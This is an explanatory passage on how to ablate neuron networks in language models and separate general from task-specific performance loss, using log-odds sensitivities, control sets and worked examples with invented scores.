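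The three kinds of control also test different things. Comparing a network with random or equally active neurons shows whether it matters more than other units. Comparing it with equally influential neurons shows whether disabling the network harms maths more than disabling them does. This last comparison can't show whether the network is unusually important in general, because the experimenter chose those neurons to cause as much general damage when disabled as the network does.

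Testing a network at several sizes helps show which of its units matter. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a simple and a strict version of the same localizer, and the two versions shared half of their LatentBeliefs units and two thirds of their CommunicativeIntent units. The effects of the two versions didn't differ credibly, so the shared units may account for most of the harm.

### Separating general from specific loss

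The next step is to fit a model with two kinds of loss:

loss on a test = sensitivity of the test × general loss + specific loss

All losses are in log-odds. If a test allows guessing, the experimenter first converts the accuracy to (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). For example, a score of 70% on questions with four options becomes 60%.

The sensitivities come from the random and equally active controls. Suppose these controls lower maths by an average of 0.30, grammar by 0.15, history by 0.20 and questions about beliefs by 0.15. Dividing each drop by the mean of the four, 0.20, gives sensitivities of 1.5, 0.75, 1 and 0.75. General damage would then affect maths twice as much as grammar, even when measured in log-odds.

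The same reasoning suggests another way to read Tsvilodub and colleagues' results. Disabling their social units did about 1.3 times as much damage to both theory of mind and pragmatics as disabling the control units. A network shared by theory of mind and pragmatics could produce this, but so could a slightly larger loss of general ability. Disabling the social units also lowered language scores by 0.13. If disabling the control units lowered them by about 0.10, one general loss would account for all three falls. If it lowered them by 0.13 or more, the extra harm would be confined to the social tests.

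### Three networks and four tests

Here are invented scores for the three networks, using tests without guessing:

| | Maths | Grammar | History | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 60.0% | 95.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Without network A | 22.4% | 94.6% | 78.4% | 68.4% |
| Without network B | 31.1% | 91.2% | 64.3% | 56.2% |
| Without network C | 27.0% | 93.4% | 72.8% | 63.4% |

Maths performance falls most in all three cases. Someone who compared only maths and grammar would call each network a maths network, since even for network B, maths falls by 29 points and grammar by 4.

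Converting the scores to losses in log-odds gives a different picture:

| | Maths | Grammar | History | Beliefs | General loss | Specific maths loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | | |
| Network A | 1.65 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| Network B | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Network C | 1.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The general loss is calculated from the three tests other than maths. For network B, their losses add up to 2.0 and their sensitivities to 2.5, so the general loss is 2.0 / 2.5, or 0.80. Maths has a sensitivity of 1.5, so this general loss should lower the maths score by 1.20. The score fell by exactly that much, so no specific loss remains. For network C, the general loss accounts for a fall of only 0.60 in maths, but the actual fall was 1.40, which leaves a specific loss of 0.80.

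To call network A specific, the experimenter must also show that the other abilities survived. This requires an equivalence test, because a non-significant fall isn't enough. Suppose the experimenter decided beforehand that a loss of up to 0.25 counts as sparing the ability. A loss of 0.25 would lower a score of 80% to about 76%. If the interval around each loss extends 0.10 either way, all three intervals for network A lie within the margin.

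Intervals this narrow would require about 5,000 history questions and about 16,000 grammar questions if the answers before and after the ablation were independent. The grammar test needs more because scores near the ceiling give less information about log-odds. Asking the same questions both times can reduce these numbers considerably, and so can replacing the easiest questions.

Network B's general loss of 0.80 doesn't yet show that the network is general, because disabling enough active neurons of any kind might cause the same damage. In this example, control sets of equally active neurons have an average general loss of 0.20. If none of 99 such sets exceeded 0.30, network B's loss would show that the model depends unusually heavily on network B's neurons. If the controls' loss had also been 0.80, the experimenter could conclude only that the ablation was too crude.

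A few vital units could produce all of network B's general loss, so the experimenter should also remove random halves of it and see whether the damage varies widely. Network A's specific loss might reflect the length of the problems rather than maths, because removing a real network may affect long and short problems in different proportions than random damage does. The experimenter could test this with long puzzles that contain no numbers. If performance on them fell as much as it did on maths, it would be wrong to call A a maths network.

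The experimenter could then look for a grammar network in the same way. A double dissociation between the grammar network and network A would support the conclusion without relying on the fitted sensitivities.

### Repeating it, and checking the procedure

A result from one model may reflect an accident of its training, so each model should count as one observation, however many questions it answers. In all six models in Han and colleagues' study, the average loss was between 18.2 and 26.4 points within domains and between 2.1 and 3.8 points across domains. That consistency is stronger evidence than thousands of extra questions for one model would be.

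Models can still differ greatly in total damage. Roll and colleagues found 81% fewer symptoms in models trained to follow instructions than in the corresponding base models, although the mix of symptoms was similar. Comparing general and specific losses within each model before combining the results prevents the most fragile model from dominating the average.

The procedure also needs testing. One check is to shuffle the task labels before choosing the neurons. Disabling the neurons chosen this way should cause no specific loss on any new test. Another check is to run the whole experiment on a model with built-in experts, such as *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*. Disabling its logic expert should cause a specific loss on maths, and disabling its language expert should cause a general loss. If the procedure can't recover those roles, classifying a network in an ordinary model as "specific"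 or "general" would tell us little.
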